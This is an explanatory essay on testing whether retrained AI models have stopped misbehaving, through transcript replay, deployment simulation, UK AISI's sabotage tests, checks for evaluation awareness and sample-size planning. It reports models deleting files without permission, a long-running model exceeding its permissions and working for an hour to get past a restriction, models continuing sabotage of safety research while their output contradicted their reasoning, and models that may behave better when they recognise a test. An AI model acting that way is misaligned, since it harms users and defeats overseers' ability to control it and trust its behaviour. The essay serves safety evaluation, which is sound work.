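Testers can use the record of an incident to put a new version in the same position. They cut the transcript just before the harmful action, give the rest to the new version, and see what it does next. This method, called replay or resampling, saves a great deal of testing because testers don't have to wait for a rare situation to recur.

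Anthropic used this method in the Mythos Preview card to study destructive actions. The company searched its staff's coding sessions for cases where Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.6 had, for example, deleted files or stopped running jobs without explicit permission. It cut each transcript just before the action and had each model produce one new action from that point. An AI judge then labelled each new action as clearly destructive, borderline or neither.

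Both models acted destructively in fewer than half of these continuations, although every transcript had originally led to a destructive action. Testers therefore need to rerun the old version too. Suppose the company restarts the old assistant from 40 transcripts that originally led to a deletion, and it deletes something in only 12 of them. The old assistant has then avoided 70% of the incidents without any retraining. If the company had tested only the new version and found the same 70%, it could easily have attributed the result to retraining.

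Anthropic used transcripts from both models. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both sets, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the transcripts. One likely reason is that transcripts chosen because Opus 4.6 did something destructive contain more of the situations it handles badly. A model may also behave unusually when it continues work in another model's style.

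This selection is a serious problem for a claim that the behaviour was confined to earlier versions, because all the known incidents may come from the old version. Replaying only those will tend to make the new version look better than it is. Anthropic's published comparison also doesn't directly test the company's claim about earlier versions. It used transcripts from several versions of Mythos Preview, but compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 rather than the early versions with the final one.

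A replay that produces only one action can also miss the behaviour, since a model might take a harmless step and then delete the files three steps later. Running each replay to the end of the task would catch this, though it takes more compute.

Replay can also test the safeguards around a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it exceeded its permissions in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, improved the model and its safeguards, and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence for the safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model has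 stopped attempting the actions they catch.

### Replaying ordinary work

Old incidents cover only the failures that somebody noticed, so the plan should also include a random sample of real tasks. Williams and colleagues do this by regenerating the last reply in real conversations. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half between releases, their method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For banned content, it got the direction right for 12 of 13 such changes, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts.

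A useful control is to replay the old version on its own conversations. Because the model is the same, any difference from what it did in real use comes from the simulation or from chance. Williams and colleagues used this control to find the source of their largest errors for GPT-5.4. They estimate that their worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, instead of 21, if the simulation had matched the real product perfectly.

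Simulating deployment works better for common behaviours than for rare ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, but the company doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an untested model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay, in which the new model receives the tool results recorded in the original session and software compares its conclusions with the old model's at each step. This is safe and inexpensive, but the recording contains no result to return if the new model makes a tool call that the old one did not.

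OpenAI filled that gap by having another model imitate the tools. It gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to some services. An AI judge then compared the simulation with the real session. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. GPT-5.5 did worse in most categories, so the method can find a regression before release.

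Tests with imitation tools still miss some failures. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, simulation caught regressions quickly, running 100 conversations in under ten minutes. But the researchers replaced every tool that could change anything with a stand-in, so the simulation did not test for lasting changes or side effects. So they also used live evaluation. The file-deleting assistant is easier to test because the company can give it copies of real folders on an isolated computer.

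### Situations the old version never reached

A new version may get into situations that its predecessor never encountered. Replay measures what a model does at a given moment but not how often it gets there:

misbehaviour per session = share of sessions that reach a tempting moment × share of those moments at which the model misbehaves

Suppose the old assistant reached such a moment in 1% of sessions and deleted something in 30% of those. The new one deletes something at only 10% of such moments, but it works for longer and reaches one in 5% of sessions. The rate per session has risen from 0.3% to 0.5%, while a replay from the old moments would show a two-thirds improvement. (These figures are invented.)

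OpenAI's long-running model is an example of this kind of change. Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their environment, but the new one often kept trying. In one case, it spent an hour looking for a way past a restriction. Records of models that gave up early could not show what a model would do after an hour of trying.

The shift seems to have mattered less for ordinary chat, where Williams and colleagues attribute a fairly small factor of 2.5 to differences between old and new conversations. But they warn that their results don't show that the method would work after a large change in what a model can do or which tools it can use.

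The company should therefore also give both versions whole tasks from the start and count how often each reaches a tempting moment. Once people start using the new version, the company can collect such moments from their sessions and restart the old version from them. If the new version does better in this test too, its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of transcripts. If the old version does better, the new one has a weakness that tests on the old incidents could not reveal.

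### UK AISI's two tests of sabotage

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* is the most complete published example of testing the same behaviour in two ways. The institute tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and had to complete a task without human help. The 297 scenarios differ in the purpose and method of the research and in whether it threatens the model's continued operation.

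In the unprompted test, the model starts a task from the beginning and has opportunities to sabotage it. In the continuation test, a separate model first writes a realistic sabotage attempt, including its reasoning. The testers cut this attempt off at various points and give it to the model under test as its own earlier work. They check whether the model reports and corrects the sabotage or actively continues it.

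The test design and figures for Mythos Preview in Anthropic's card match UK AISI's, though the card doesn't name the partner that produced them. The card also covers an earlier checkpoint and gives details of the realism checks.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started sabotage unprompted | never | never | never | never |
| Continued sabotage | 12% (earlier checkpoint), 7% (later) | 3% | 4% | never |
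| Output contradicted its reasoning, when it continued | 65% | 5% | 8% | not applicable |
| Mentioned a possible test, unprompted test | 12% | 0% | 16% | not published |
| Mentioned a possible test, continuation test | 2.2% | 0.5% | 3.9% | not published |
| Told real sessions from test copies of similar tasks | 78% | 76% | 66% | not published |

AI graders flagged a few unprompted runs as sabotage, but human reviewers attributed all of them to grading errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused the tasks. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so their clean records are more informative than that of the Opus 4.5 snapshot from the previous round, which often refused.

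It isn't entirely clear which checkpoint the 65% describes. Anthropic says results come from an early version unless it notes otherwise, while UK AISI gives the 65% alongside the later checkpoint's 7%. The later checkpoint may therefore be as deceptive as the table suggests, or less so.

Neither account gives the number of runs, but the percentages imply a minimum. If 5% of Opus 4.6's continuations contradicted its reasoning, there were at least 19 continuations, since one in 18 would round to 6%. If those 19 were about 3% of its runs, Opus 4.6 had more than 500 runs, assuming these are simple proportions. If the other models had as many, chance alone would produce a fall as large as that from 12% to 7%, or a gap as large as that between 7% and 3%, less than 1% of the time. But this calculation assumes the runs were independent, and some probably started from different points in the same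 sabotage attempt.

### Why the plan needs both tests

All four models scored zero on the unprompted test, and no later version can score lower. The test can put an upper limit on sabotage, but it can't show that one version is better than another. The continuation test produced enough cases to compare versions, and it showed an improvement between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints and a gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessor.

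The continuation test is less direct because it places the model in a situation that may never arise. UK AISI is unsure whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it, but says the result matters in practice because a model in a research team may inherit work from another model. Anthropic considers the weakness in Mythos Preview fairly narrow, in the context of general improvements.

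The company with the coding assistant could use the same pair of tests. In the first, the assistant gets an untouched folder to tidy. In the second, it takes over a session in which someone or something has already begun deleting the wrong files, and the testers see whether it stops and tells the user. The company would need both, because the first test alone could miss an assistant that makes an existing mistake much worse, and the second alone would not show how often the assistant makes the initial mistake itself.

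### Checking whether either version recognised the test

The company also has to measure evaluation awareness in both versions, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In UK AISI's unprompted runs, Opus 4.6 never mentioned that it might be in a test, while Mythos Preview did so in 12% of runs. Both models scored zero, but Mythos Preview's score is weaker evidence that it would behave well outside a test.

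Retraining can itself raise a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that some of OpenAI's training of o3 against scheming at least doubled this awareness.

Souly and colleagues found a way to check whether a model recognises a test from its environment or from its task. They reran tasks from their own institute's real use of Claude Code in the test environment. If a model can tell these copies from the real sessions, something about the environment is unrealistic. If it recognises only the sabotage scenarios as tests, the cause is probably the task itself. In that first round, even the best model was right about the copies only 62% of the time. On a similar check a few months later, Mythos Preview reached 78%, so an environment that was realistic enough for one version may not be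 for the next.

Models are less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all ordinary evaluations. If the new version improves on invented scenarios but not on replayed conversations, the company should suspect that some of the improvement comes from the model's awareness that it is being tested.

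### How many runs each version needs

Retraining can make other behaviours worse, so the company will also want to show that it hasn't. A non-inferiority test can rule out an increase in unwanted behaviour larger than a stated margin, though no finite test can rule out every increase.

Suppose both versions misbehave in 2% of runs, and the company wants to rule out a rise of one percentage point. It accepts a 5% risk of passing a version that really is one point worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing a version that is no worse. If p is the rate and d is the margin, the number of runs needed for each version is about:

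n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With p = 0.02 and d = 0.01:

n = 6.18 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.0001 = about 2,400

The number rises quickly for rarer behaviour if the company keeps the margin at half the original rate:

| Rate in both versions | Increase to rule out | Runs per version |
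|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | about 200 |
| 2% | 1 point | about 2,400 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 points | about 25,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.01 points | about 250,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | about 50 million |

Each version has to produce roughly 50 cases of the behaviour, or about 40 in the top row. Replay can therefore greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If restarting from old incidents raises the rate of the behaviour from 0.2% to 20%, the company needs about 200 runs instead of 25,000, although the result then applies only to the moments it restarted from.

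A company can also make the test easier to pass by choosing a wide margin. If a behaviour occurs in 0.2% of runs, a few hundred runs can rule out a rise of one percentage point. But a rise of just under one point would mean nearly six times as many cases. The company should therefore set the margin in advance and explain why an increase of that size would be acceptable.

Showing that a behaviour has fallen sharply takes fewer runs. If retraining cut the deletion rate from 2% to 0.2%, 500 runs of each version would have a better than 80% chance of revealing a fall. The old version would make about ten deletions and the new version about one. That would be convincing evidence that retraining had helped, but not that the new rate was as low as 0.2%.

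All these figures assume that the runs are independent, so the company may need more if it repeats the same tasks.

### Staged use, then an outside check

After the tests, the company should release the new version to a limited group and monitor it closely. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model this way and used them to build new tests. It reports that improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use.

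The company should decide in advance how much use it will observe. Suppose it wants to show that the assistant deletes files in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tidying sessions. If its monitor catches every case, 3,000 sessions without a deletion are enough by the rule of three. A less sensitive monitor would require more. But if the company treats each deletion as a one-off and restarts the count until it reaches 3,000 sessions in a row without one, even an assistant that deletes files in 1 session in 1,000 will eventually pass, after about 19,000 sessions on average.

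A rule that allows no cases can also fail a good model. An assistant with a true deletion rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions has a 26% chance of at least one deletion in 3,000 sessions. The company could instead plan to observe 4,750 sessions and allow one deletion, which supports the same limit. That assistant would then pass 92% of the time.

OpenAI restored limited access to its long-running model after improving it. In July 2026, it wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. It didn't publish the number of sessions or the share of cases its monitor catches, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on how often serious circumvention happens.

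Finally, someone without a stake in the result should repeat the main tests on the released version. They need access to the earlier version and to some tasks that the developer has never seen. UK AISI's study came close, but the institute tested pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Repeating even part of the continuation test on the released models would show whether the results still applied.

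Outsiders rarely have private records to replay, but public conversations can partly replace them. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of public chats with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When predicting which of two models would behave better, the method was right 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to settle a disputed claim by itself. OpenAI also points out that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that people now use AI differently. WildChat contains no long agent sessions, so an outsider testing the coding assistant would still need the developer's records or realistic invented tasks.

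### Three ways to word the claim

A company should word its claim to match its evidence. The most modest claim is that the behaviour was **not observed**: "Our monitors found no unwanted deletions in 3,000 tidying sessions with the final version." To support this, the company has to identify the version and publish the number of sessions and its best estimate of the monitor's recall. It doesn't need to have tested the old version, because it is only reporting what its monitors found. Anthropic made this kind of claim when it said it found no clear case of a cover-up in the final Mythos Preview, but it didn't give the number of sessions.

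A stronger claim sets an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs in specified situations: "When tidying a folder with full permissions, the final version deletes a wanted file in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, with 95% confidence. The old version did so in 1 in 100." This requires an agreed definition of the behaviour, a fixed checkpoint, and a test that catches the behaviour in the old version. The company must test both versions in the same varied situations, including held-out ones, and check whether either version recognised the tests. Staged use must then reach an amount set in advance. OpenAI made a claim of this form when it predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 1 in 35,000 ChatGPT replies, and it published the assumptions behind the number.

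The most ambitious claim is that the company has found and removed the cause. It might say, for example, that the old version deleted files because its training rewarded a tidy folder regardless of what was lost, and that it has corrected that reward. The company would have to show that correcting only the reward stops the deletions, even on unfamiliar tasks and after further training, and that restoring the faulty reward brings them back.

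OpenAI has published part of such a case. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, trained the long-running model to remember them, and reports that the model then behaved as intended for longer. The cause is plausible, and the training addresses it. But OpenAI also changed the monitoring and the users' controls, and published no measurements that separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the training. Even with those measurements, it would still need to set an upper limit on how often the final version breaks instructions, because a model might break them for reasons other than forgetting.
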